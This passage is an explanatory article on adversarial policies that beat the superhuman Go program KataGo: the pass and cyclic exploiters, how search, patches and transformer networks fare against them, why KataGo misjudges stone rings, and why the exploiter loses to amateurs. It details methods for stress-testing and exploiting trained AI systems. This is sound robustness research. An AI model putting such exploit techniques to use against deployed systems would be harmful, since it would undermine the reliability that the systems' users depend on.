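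Even a program that played random moves along the outer edge of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White against the same network playing without search. These wins usually depended on the komi bonus, so the program almost never won as Black. The trained exploiter won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

The exploiter was also fitted closely to one network. As it trained against the final network, its win rate against the first checkpoint in its curriculum fell to about 22 per cent, although a program playing random moves beat that checkpoint every game.

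A small amount of search stops the attack. The table gives the pass exploiter's win rates with each way of modelling the victim:

| KataGo's visits per move | Sampling variant | Recursive variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | – |
| 8 | 15.3% | 87.8% |
| 16 | – | 8% |

KataGo was safe from this attack with 32 visits or more, and giving the exploiter more search did not help. Search protected KataGo because, once it tries a pass and then a pass in reply, it reaches the end of the game and uses the actual score instead of the network's estimate. Both predictions Gleave made after the robot experiments therefore held for this attack.

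### Was it a real loss?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost these games. Under human scoring, the scattered stones would come off the board as dead and KataGo would win easily. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo was made for people to play with, and that its users would want it to pass in such a position.

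Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set up to use. KataGo trained on many rule sets, and its network receives the current one as part of its input. The rule set in these games was the most common one, but David Wu estimated that it made up only a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 20 per cent if nearly identical rule sets are counted. The team had turned off an option that makes KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. One of the team added in the LessWrong discussion that none of the area-scoring rules KataGo has supported would have given it the win in the published example games. Those rules remove only stones that are provably dead, and the exploiter's stones were not.

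Another commenter in the same discussion accepted most of this but doubted that it mattered. The commenter argued that positions full of hopeless enemy stones are probably rare in self-play, so the network had little chance to learn about them, and that a few search visits are enough to correct the mistake. Training the network to handle these positions might also make it slightly weaker at ordinary Go, in the commenter's view.

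The reply settles the question about the rules. The network had the rules as an input and still misjudged the score by more than 200 points, which is an error whatever KataGo is for. The doubt about the attack's importance is harder to dismiss, because people normally run KataGo with far more than 32 visits. If the pass attack were the only result, it would show that a policy head has blind spots and that a little search corrects this one.

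### Patching the victim and attacking again

To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it to pass too early. The patched program may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory, which is territory the opponent could not take even if the owner passed on every turn. It also may not play inside that territory, because it could fill in its own liberties and lose the stones.

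The pass exploiter lost all 1,600 of its test games against the patched program. The patch only slightly weakened KataGo in normal play. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits. However, the patch makes KataGo tiresome for people to play against, because it keeps playing long after the game is decided.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, groups of both colours stand next to each other, and whichever side moves first there loses its stones. Players should leave the area alone and pass if nothing else remains. In one example, unpatched KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play, loses its stones and loses by 25.5. The weakness was discovered by training another exploiter from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint. This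 exploiter learned to set up one seki after another against the patched program, but it lost to the unpatched one.

Wang and colleagues then trained the cyclic exploiter from random initialisation against the patched KataGo. It won all 1,048 test games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when the program had 4,096 visits per move, a setting estimated to play well above the level of the best human players. The team also tested it on ordinary KataGo to check that it was not just exploiting the patch. It won all 1,000 games without search and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones on the board, so the argument about dead stones does not apply to it.

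## How does the cyclic attack win, and why does KataGo miss it?

The cyclic exploiter wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing it. It first places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them. Once KataGo's surrounding stones connect into a loop, they form what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The exploiter then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties.

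A large ring around enemy stones has to survive like any other group, even if it looks strong. It must make two eyes, connect to other living stones, or capture some of the stones around it. The enemy stones inside take up space where the ring could have made eyes. Once the exploiter has closed off the outside too, the two sides race to capture each other, and KataGo has to defend its ring in time.

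### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, annotated a typical win for *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. KataGo, with a patch that stops it from passing early, plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The exploiter, a checkpoint from late in training, plays White with 600 visits.

- By move 9, White has made several poor opening moves, and KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90 per cent. Pelrine agrees that a human in a high-level match would have a large advantage here.
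- At move 20, White begins a square block of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this block is dead. Elsewhere, White mostly plays on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black.
- At move 74, White starts using the "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves it gradually surrounds Black's stones in the top left, which loop around the block.
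- Until move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. White's move 189 takes away the last chance.
- Play goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

A human playing Black would have had more than a hundred moves to see the encirclement forming. Pelrine thinks anyone who normally plays at KataGo's level would easily find a saving move, and that even someone who had played for only a few months might. He suspects White's low moves along the edges help the trap work, because Black becomes so strong in the centre that KataGo leaves many of White's later moves there unanswered.

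The exploiter does not depend on a memorised sequence of moves. Pelrine also looked at ten games that the exploiter lost, and in every one it had built a ring or was one stone short of one. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let KataGo escape, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo would play without looking ahead. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may still not have detected the threat, since most of those moves were also ordinary ways to finish off a won game.

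The attack needs a large board. Wang and colleagues tested the exploiter against KataGo with 8,192 visits on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19. The exploiter won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, which were also the boards on which it built rings. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain its failure on smaller boards, because it never won on the 9-by-9 board despite training on it as often as on the 12-by-12 board, in 4 per cent of games each.

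### What KataGo predicts while it is losing

In the games it loses, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the exploiter captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues tracked this error with a standard measure, the negative logarithm of the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. The error is about 0.69 if a program gives each side an even chance, and about 4.6 if it gives itself a 99 per cent chance of winning and then loses. For KataGo with 4,096 visits, the average error in lost games stayed well above its self-play level for most of the game, and fell close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

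Some games have several collapses. In another game in *Game analysis*, unpatched KataGo plays White with 4,096 visits, and its estimates between moves 248 and 272 are as follows:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The exploiter captured the ring on move 273. The swings came during a ko, a shape in which the players could take turns capturing single stones forever if the rules didn't forbid recapturing immediately. Each player therefore makes a threat somewhere else before recapturing. These threats and replies probably delayed the capture of the ring, sometimes beyond the point that KataGo's search reached.

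The exploiter's estimates changed much more slowly over the same stretch of the game and were less confident. Its network is much smaller than KataGo's, so size alone doesn't explain KataGo's error.

### Why more search helps but is not a cure

The pass attack from the previous section stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. The cyclic attack survives far more search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
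|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | ordinary | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | ordinary | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | ordinary | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because each comes from 50 games. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 69 to 91 per cent and from about 58 to 84 per cent, so the drop from 82 to 72 per cent could be due to chance. The fall from over 95 per cent is less likely to be due to chance. Ten million visits is far outside normal use, since one move takes more than an hour even on a high-end home computer.

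When the attack fails, the exploiter loses by a wide margin, because it has given up most of the board to set the trap. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, includes two sample games that the exploiter lost to KataGo with ten million visits. The margins were 127.5 and 282.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections.

More search could lower the exploiter's win rate without improving KataGo's judgment of rings. Wang and colleagues point out that as KataGo searches more, the exploiter's model of KataGo becomes less accurate and KataGo's play moves further from the play the exploiter trained against. With more search, KataGo might also build fewer rings.

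To get around these problems, the researchers studied fixed positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. He chose positions where the right and wrong moves were clearly different. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. They repeated this with six other positions in which the ring could be captured just three moves after the decisive mistake.

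| Visits | Correct in the ten positions | Correct in the six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo found the right move in the last of the short traps with 2.5 million visits, but not with 1 million. Because this test doesn't involve the exploiter or its model of KataGo, the improvement must come from KataGo's own search. The sample is small, and Pelrine chose the positions by hand.

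Search helps because the capture eventually appears in the tree. Once the ring is off the board, even a network that misjudges rings can identify which side is ahead. Until the search reaches that point, every position in the tree contains the intact ring, and the network rates nearly all of them as won, so the saving move looks no better than many others. The search can also use up its visits on threats that require a reply but only delay the capture.

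The exploiter learned to take advantage of this by setting longer traps. The positions in the table came from games against an older checkpoint of the exploiter, which had trained against victims using at most 256 visits. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games won by that checkpoint with 25 in which the finished exploiter beat KataGo playing with ten million visits. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. If an unguided search considered ten moves at every step, looking two moves further ahead would make its tree a hundred times larger.

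Part of that difference could come from which games were sampled. The sample included only games KataGo lost, and with ten million visits it escapes more of the short traps. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the exploiter won most of its games at that setting.

They also gave KataGo a billion visits per position, about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, on five positions from random games it had lost with a million visits. KataGo could still have won from each position, but it chose a losing move in all five.

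### How the exploiter arrived at the ring

The exploiter found other weaknesses before it found the cyclic attack. Pelrine examined samples of its games at regular points in training. Early on, it beat weak KataGo checkpoints that played without search, using traps that took very few moves to work, but he could find no consistent plan in its play.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating the strongest KataGo network without search by luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties. The adversary surrounded the group with kos and with stones that KataGo could have captured on the next move. KataGo often lost the whole group by filling one of its last two liberties to keep two parts connected. The group sometimes formed a ring, but more often it didn't. This strategy almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

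From about 270 million steps, the exploiter mostly built rings. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, when its traps became long enough to beat it. Successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seem to have needed at least three moves between the decisive mistake and the capture.

Training against KataGo alone gave the exploiter a specialised plan, which changed as KataGo received more search. The exploiter found several ways to beat KataGo when it played without search, and kept the one that could also be made to work when KataGo searched. The earlier attacks also suggest that KataGo had a wider problem with large groups running out of liberties, of which the ring was the most useful case.

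### Is the ring itself the problem?

To test whether the closed ring matters, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed in only one or two stones. In one hand-built pair, swapping the colours of two stones completes or breaks the ring. The score, the liberties, the life or death of every group and the best next moves stay the same, but many KataGo checkpoints evaluate the two boards very differently. In a second pair, taken from a real game against KataGo, changing one stone had the same effect.

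David Wu reports similar results from editing positions himself. KataGo's error went away once the surrounding stones no longer formed a loop, even when the inner group was still completely surrounded. So an enemy group trapped inside KataGo's stones isn't enough to cause the mistake.

KataGo can also misjudge a ring that isn't fully closed, as it did at move 189 of the game above, when its ring was still one stone short. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats such a shape as a ring already. Go players, too, often regard stones with a small gap between them as connected, because the opponent can't separate them.

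The team compared the attacked network's activations on the paired positions, without search, to find where in the network the difference arises. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each intersection on the board. Two or three channels at layer 26 stood out because their values changed across the entire board when one stone broke the ring. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable.

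The team made three further comparisons:

- They ran the same ring position through the attacked network and through a later checkpoint that had trained on ring positions. The same channels differed.
- They used a pair in which the ring was safe. The same channels changed, but less strongly.
- They used a pair in which the ring was already broken and the altered stone made no difference to it. The channels showed nothing unusual.

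The last comparison makes it unlikely that these channels simply react to any changed stone, but it is less clear that they cause the error. Across nine checkpoints, the networks that had trained on rings began to differ sharply from the others around layer 21, several layers before these channels. Wang and colleagues therefore say layer 26 may only be where an earlier mistake shows most strongly.

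The experiment is also weaker than the masking test on the simulated robots, in which Gleave and colleagues changed what the runner received and it then won. In the KataGo experiment, the researchers measured the channels but did not change them to see whether the program would then defend its ring. They suggest trying such an intervention on the channels.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu hypothesizes that the network counts the same liberties several times as information travels around the ring, so the group looks very safe no matter how few liberties it has.

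KataGo's convolutional network mostly uses small filters that calculate each point's new values from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves about one point per layer, except in a few places where the network mixes in summaries of the whole board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could learn to add them up along the chain of stones.

A simplified version of such a count shows what would go wrong. Number the stones along a group and let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the number of liberties credited to stone i. At each layer, the stone receives a running total from the neighbour on one side:

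$$r_i(t+1) = r_{i-1}(t) + \ell_{i-1}, \qquad r_i(0)=0$$

A second total is counted in the other direction. In a straight row of five stones with one liberty each, the middle stone gets 2 from the left and 2 from the right. Adding its own liberty gives the correct count of 5.

On a ring, the totals never reach an end, so they count the same liberties again. In a ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties, the total from each direction is 6 after 20 layers and 12 after 40. The two totals then add up to 24, four times the true number, and a group with 24 liberties would need no defence.

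To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. That is harder to learn, and Wu argues that ordinary games rarely require it. He estimates that large rings in real danger appear in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers can span them, so the network handles them well. Wu has said he is more than 70 per cent confident that this is broadly the right explanation.

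The paired positions fit Wu's account, because breaking the ring also breaks the loop the count would follow. However, according to Wang and colleagues, a separate hand-written algorithm already gives KataGo's network liberty counts as part of its input, so the error can't simply come from missing information about the ring's current liberties. This doesn't refute Wu, since the network still has to evaluate a group's status several moves ahead, which the current count doesn't settle.

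The activation study doesn't confirm the hypothesis either. It found channels that respond to rings, but didn't show that they contain a count of liberties. Confirming that would require showing that the values in the network rise as the double count predicts, for instance with the length of the ring or the number of liberties around it.

Go programs have also had trouble with other long-range patterns, and they often misread ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at a time. Whether the group escapes depends on what is at the far end, which may be dozens of moves away. Wu dealt with this in KataGo by adding a hand-written ladder reader.

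Wang and colleagues also made a board on which Black can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects those two; otherwise, Black connects any other two. When KataGo plays itself on this board, Black still loses 40 per cent of games, probably because a single wrong reply loses the game. The board has no ring for KataGo to count around, so Wu's explanation for rings can't explain all such failures.

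### Would a different kind of network avoid the error?

If convolution causes the problem, a network that doesn't rely on it should do better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by replacing the main part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer. Theirs divided the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. Within a single layer, every patch can use information from every other patch, so information doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

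The transformer had the same inputs and kinds of output as KataGo. It learned by self-play, starting with a 4-layer network and ending with a 16-layer one, which took 563 GPU-days. All its training games came from transformer networks, so the flaw could not have come from KataGo's games.

The program's strength matters because losses by a weak program would prove little. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on this experiment, rates it just below superhuman at 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang, lost to Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated opening pattern that has troubled other programs, and then won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that pattern. Three games are a small sample, but together with its results against KataGo and on a public Go server, they suggest that it plays at the level of a top professional.

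The original exploiter, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but now tended to build smaller inner groups on very crowded boards.

In one of these games, the exploiter had its inner group in place by move 49, and the transformer completed the ring around it at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner group, which should have given the ring room to live. The exploiter then played back into the empty space and built a new inner group. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the exploiter captured it at move 335.

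The attack took 409 GPU-days of additional training, almost three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer, on top of the compute used to train the original exploiter. The 78 per cent win rate therefore shows that the weakness exists, but is little evidence of how easily an attacker starting from scratch would find it.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a 10-block convolutional network by the same self-play method. The exploiter trained against the transformer beat this network too, so its attack is not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to rings early in training, and more so as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which may mean transformers resist the attack slightly better.

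These results rule out convolution as the only cause of ring errors. Wu could still be right about KataGo, because two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it may still need several steps to work out which stones connect into a ring. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

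They suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails badly on groups that form a ring.

Another experiment complicates this explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two 10-block networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. One was fully convolutional, like KataGo, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. They then tested how both handled rings in 24 of the cyclic exploiter's games and ladders in a collection of human games:

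| | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in recognising rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| "Attack probability" | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in reading ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |

Both networks learned from the same games, so the improvement must come from the design. The improvement also extends to ladders, as one would expect if convolutional networks have a general difficulty with long-range patterns. The convolutional network did badly on rings even though it had learned only from human games, so self-play can't be necessary for this kind of error.

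The comparison is limited because these networks are much smaller and weaker than the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, and because Ju and colleagues tested them on existing games. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did fairly well against the original exploiter, but it lost most of its games once the exploiter had trained against it. The mixed network might also lose to an exploiter trained against it.

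Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so these networks may all have trained on too few examples. The exploiter's network fits this explanation. It is small and convolutional, but it learned to judge rings well enough to win after training on hundreds of thousands of games against KataGo. A shortage of examples doesn't explain why KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99 per cent instead of giving a less certain figure. Double counting would explain this for a convolutional network, because it would make the ring look safer than an ordinary group. No one yet knows how a transformer comes to make the same mistake.

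## Why does the exploiter lose to amateurs?

The cyclic exploiter evaluates large rings well enough to trap a program that outplays every human, but it handles most of the rest of Go so badly that people who have barely learned the game can beat it.

### Games against people

Tony Wang, who invented the exploiter's tree search, is a Go novice. He played the finished versions of both exploiters, which used 600 visits per move. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists the four games, all of which he won:

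| Exploiter | His colour | His winning margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | White | 65.5 points | 194 |
| Cyclic | Black | 36.5 points | 253 |
| Pass | White | 314.5 points | 428 |
| Pass | Black | 253.5 points | 473 |

The board has only 361 intersections, so the games against the pass exploiter could last as long as they did only because captures made room for new stones. The amateur probably captured the exploiter's stray stones before passing, which is enough to defeat the trick. The cyclic exploiter lost by much less, perhaps because its plan requires it to fight over groups.

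The team also let the public play the cyclic exploiter for a month on KGS, an online Go server, under the username Adversary 0. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu. Amateur ranks count down from about 30 kyu for a complete beginner to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. A 17-kyu player knows the rules and some basic tactics. GNU Go, a much older free program, ranks between 10 and 11 kyu on the same server.

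Wang and colleagues write that their exploiters lose to most amateurs. Judging by its KGS rank, the cyclic exploiter was roughly an even match for 17-kyu players, so it must have beaten some people. But the rank also reflects Adversary 0's games against other Go programs, and would have risen because the cyclic attack worked on some of them. People could also play it repeatedly and learn its habits, which would have lowered the rank.

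The four games are weak evidence by themselves. One person played them all, and he knew both tricks in advance. He won both games against the cyclic exploiter, but at 95 per cent confidence his true chance of winning could be as low as 16 per cent. The KGS games are much better evidence that the exploiter plays at a novice's level.

Another limitation of both tests is that the exploiter's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that the exploiter would not have won many more games with an accurate model of the human players.

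### What a rating scale would predict

If a player's Elo rating is D points above an opponent's, the player's expected share of wins is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

In the Elo system, a 97 per cent win rate against KataGo would put the exploiter about 604 points above it. If an amateur beat the exploiter in 90 per cent of games, a figure chosen only for illustration, the amateur would rate another 382 points higher, or 986 points above KataGo. Elo then predicts that the amateur would beat KataGo in 99.7 per cent of games.

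Wang and colleagues put KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, and the exploiter won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo with eight times as much search. By these figures, an amateur who beats the exploiter would need a rating of at least 5,486, which is absurd because the best human player in the world had 3,845.

The problem remains even if the amateur beats the exploiter in far fewer than the assumed 90 per cent of games. Elo in effect multiplies odds. The exploiter's odds of beating KataGo are 97 to 3 and the amateur's odds of beating the exploiter are 9 to 1, so Elo predicts odds of 291 to 1 in the amateur's favour against KataGo. With 16 per cent, the lowest win rate compatible with Tony Wang's two wins, the odds are still about 6 to 1, which means he would beat KataGo in 86 per cent of games. For Elo to give an amateur a 1 per cent chance against KataGo, the amateur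 would have to beat the exploiter only about three times in 10,000 games.

Elo ratings therefore cannot describe how these three players perform against each other. Elo works when the same skills decide every match, so that a player who does well against one opponent does well against others of similar strength. The exploiter's results against KataGo depend on a skill that is almost useless against a person.

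### How far does the attack transfer?

Many possible opponents fall between the exact network the exploiter trained against and a human beginner, and tests against some of them show where the attack stops working.

The pass exploiter became more specialised as it trained. For much of its training, it won more than 90 per cent of games against both the first checkpoint in its curriculum and the final network, but its win rate against the first checkpoint later fell to about 22 per cent. That checkpoint never changed, so the drop came from changes in the exploiter's play. The exploiter's average winning margin against the final network kept growing after its win rate was close to 100 per cent, so training was still changing its play, and nothing preserved what worked against the first checkpoint.

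A comparison of two exploiters, one trained against each of these networks, gave a similar result. Each exploiter did better against the network it had trained against than against the other one, however much search the opponent used. Playing strength alone can't explain this, because the exploiter trained against the stronger network did worse against the weaker one.

The cyclic exploiter has met a wider range of opponents. Using an exploiter against an opponent it never met in training is called zero-shot transfer. The last four rows of this table are tests of that kind:

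| Opponent | Visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 40-block network | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 40-block network | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| KataGo, later 60-block network | 200 | 50 | 100% |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |
| Vision transformer | 512 | – | 2.5% |

The exploiter won 8 games against Leela Zero, another open-source program modelled on DeepMind's, and 5 against ELF OpenGo. With so few wins, its true win rate could be roughly 3 to 12 per cent against Leela Zero and 1 to 8 per cent against ELF, so there's no clear difference between them. At these settings, both programs beat KataGo with 128 visits in most games, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with that much search. The games against ELF on the project's *Transfer* page were chosen because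 the exploiter won them, but it typically lost to ELF.

The steep drop between KataGo and the other programs must come from how the programs play, not how much they search. KataGo with ten million visits still lost 72 per cent of its games, while ELF with 80,000 visits lost 3.5 per cent.

The result against the 60-block network suggests that the exploiter may be fitted to patterns of play that KataGo's networks share, more than to the weights of one network. The 60-block network is larger than any the exploiter trained against, but KataGo's networks of different sizes all learn from the same pool of self-play games. Leela Zero, ELF and the transformer learned from games of their own. The 60-block network had only 200 visits per move, so it was an easier test than the others.

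Another result shows that shared training games aren't always enough. Wang and colleagues later trained the cyclic exploiter further against 60-block networks that had practised on ring positions. It won 47 per cent of games against the last of them with 4,096 visits, but only 12.75 per cent against an 18-block KataGo network with the same number of visits. As with the pass exploiter, this training made it worse against an old opponent. Its win rate against the original 40-block network fell from 97.3 to 55.8 per cent.

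An exploiter doesn't necessarily lose its old abilities when it trains against a new opponent. Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest exploiter and training the exploiter to beat the hardened KataGo. The exploiters could generally beat the victims from all earlier rounds, even though the training data no longer included games against those victims. In that experiment, each victim developed directly from the previous one and every exploiter attacked rings, so whatever beat the newest victim probably also worked on the earlier, less trained ones.

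The exploiter won five games against ELF, or 3.5 per cent. By the Elo formula, a player who wins that share of games is 576 points weaker than the opponent. Wang and colleagues estimate ELF's rating at these settings as at least 4,395, so this result would give the exploiter a rating of about 3,820, close to that of the best human in the world. Yet the same exploiter ranks at 17 kyu on KGS. An ordinary 17-kyu player would practically never beat ELF, so ELF must share some of KataGo's weakness, even though the exploiter usually fails to exploit it.

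### Escaping the trap by accident

The transfer results raise a puzzle. If Leela Zero and ELF also misjudge rings, why do they usually win?

An experienced Go player who had watched many of the games offered an explanation in the LessWrong discussion *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. The programs all misjudge the same final positions, but on the way there they choose differently among almost equally good moves. The exploiter takes a long time to build its trap and is objectively losing while it does. Many ordinary moves would ruin the trap by chance. An exploiter trained only against KataGo can leave those moves available as long as KataGo tends not to play them, but another program may play one without detecting the trap.

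According to the same commenter, the exploiter plays carelessly even after the trap has worked. It often reaches a winning position, then makes several mistakes that would each let its opponent recover before it captures the ring. KataGo rarely takes these chances, so the exploiter never learns that its moves were mistakes. People who use the trick usually close off every escape once they are winning.

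This is one observer's impression, not a count of moves, but it agrees with Kellin Pelrine's study of games the exploiter lost. In some of those games, the exploiter missed a chance to capture the ring.

Games against the weakest KataGo checkpoint in the cyclic exploiter's curriculum provide a further clue. Pelrine's samples from the exploiter's training include five of these games at each stage. The exploiter soon learned to beat the checkpoint, but at around 220 million training steps, when it was learning to trap large groups, its win rate began to fall, though not to zero. The checkpoint didn't seem to judge the traps any better than stronger versions did, but it made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, including unnecessary ones, and some of those moves happened to save the group.

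Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who often defend at random because they cannot tell whether a defence is necessary. A strong program plays elsewhere if it considers its stones safe, since a wasted move loses points. When it is wrong about a ring, playing elsewhere lets the exploiter complete the trap. A beginner who captures every stone in reach may lose points all over the board but still save the group the exploiter is trying to capture.

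This would help explain why such weak players beat the exploiter, but nobody has checked it against the KGS games. A simple test would be to go through those games and see whether the human defended an endangered ring knowingly, defended it by accident, or never built a ring.

### What made the exploiter so narrow?

The most obvious cause is that the reward counts only results against the current victim, so training reinforces moves that work against KataGo even if they would lose to everyone else.

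The way the exploiter improved also suggests that it was not simply getting better at Go. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the project recalls that the team considered cancelling the training run against the patched KataGo. A few days later, the exploiter found a strategy that worked, and its win rate suddenly rose. A player who was getting better at Go in general would more likely have improved gradually. This isn't conclusive, since a win rate near zero can hide a lot of gradual learning.

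A second cause, separate from the reward, is that the exploiter trained only on positions from games against versions of KataGo. Most of these opponents played excellent Go apart from their blind spot, so the exploiter had little practice at punishing a beginner's mistakes. They also seldom punished certain mistakes the exploiter made. The exploiter probably misjudges positions that rarely came up in those games, just as KataGo misjudges positions that its self-play rarely reached.

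In these experiments the two causes always occur together, because each game provides both the positions and the reward. To separate them, researchers could also train the exploiter's network to evaluate positions from ordinary games, while still rewarding its play only for beating KataGo. If the exploiter then did much better against people, its lack of experience would be the larger problem.

Random initialisation is a less convincing explanation. The exploiter that set up seki positions against the patched KataGo started from the weights of an early checkpoint, so it had already learned some Go from self-play. It still relied on a trick that fails against the unpatched program.

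That result shows that prior knowledge of Go doesn't prevent an exploiter from finding a narrow trick. It is weaker evidence about amateurs, because Wang and colleagues report no games between this exploiter and people. The exploiter may have kept enough of its original ability to beat a novice. Losing to full-strength KataGo doesn't rule that out, since practically everyone loses to KataGo in ordinary play.

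The size of the network can't be the main cause either. The exploiter's network is far smaller than KataGo's, which must limit how well it could ever play. But the weak checkpoint that escaped many of the traps has a network of the same size. It had trained for about 45 million steps, against 545 million for the finished exploiter, and it played without search while the exploiter used 600 visits. A network this small can therefore learn to play well enough to cause the exploiter trouble.

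It is harder to tell how much the exploiter's wrong model of the human contributes to its losses. Wang and colleagues argue that a correct model would not have changed much, because the exploiter also transfers poorly between KataGo checkpoints. In those games the search could use the actual opponent's network, so a wrong model can't explain the poor results. The exploiter also won some games against Leela Zero and ELF, even though its search wrongly modelled them as KataGo.

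But some exploiters depend heavily on search. Tseng and colleagues trained one that won 81 per cent of games against a hardened KataGo when the exploiter used search, and 13 per cent when it did not. Much of its strength came from looking ahead with a good model of the opponent. If the search still predicts KataGo's replies when the opponent is human, it might do more harm than good, for instance by wrongly predicting that the human will ignore a threat. This may explain some of the exploiter's weakness on KGS.

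Wang and colleagues describe a version of their search that could settle the question, although they did not use it against people. It draws the opponent's moves from a separate network trained to predict them. A network that imitated 17-kyu players would give the exploiter a much fairer match against those players. If the exploiter's rank then rose by only a few steps, the original opponent model would have been a minor handicap. The poor transfer between checkpoints suggests a small rise, but this is only a guess because a human beginner differs from a KataGo checkpoint in so many ways.

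### Did it have to be weak against everyone else?

The exploiter may play poorly against people because beating KataGo requires moves that are bad against other opponents. In that case, no amount of extra training could produce an exploiter that is also good at ordinary Go. Another possibility is that its training never required it to play well against anyone else, in which case a different training programme could produce an exploiter that does both.

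Some of the exploiter's bad moves are part of the trap, and to set it the exploiter gives up most of the rest of the board. A player who follows this plan against every opponent gives up just as much against a beginner.

But a player doesn't have to follow the same plan in every game. A player who knows when the opponent is KataGo can set the trap in those games and play normally in others. Pelrine learned the attack by studying the exploiter's games and used it to beat KataGo, and learning it did not reduce his playing strength to 17 kyu. Even a player who isn't told who the opponent is could start with sound moves and set the trap only if the replies look like KataGo's.

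Other mistakes don't seem to help the attack. Even against KataGo, giving back a won position makes the exploiter slightly less likely to win. The commenter's comparison of the exploiter with people who use the trick suggests that a player can combine the cyclic attack with sound play. The exploiter doesn't play soundly because KataGo so rarely punished its mistakes.

The evidence so far suggests that the exploiter loses to amateurs because its training never required ordinary skill. It does not show that such a small network could also learn ordinary play without losing some of its success against KataGo. The robot experiments are only a partial comparison, but the runner that practised against both kinds of blocker became only slightly worse in ordinary games.

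The equivalent experiment in Go would train an exploiter on a mixture of games, some against KataGo and some against ordinary players of many strengths, and tell its network which kind of opponent it faced. If its rank on KGS rose while it kept winning 97 per cent of games against KataGo, the weakness against amateurs would have come from the training. If one result improved only when the other got worse, even with a larger network and more training, there would be a trade-off between beating KataGo and beating ordinary players. A version that isn't told which kind of opponent it faces would show how much of that trade-off comes from not knowing the opponent.

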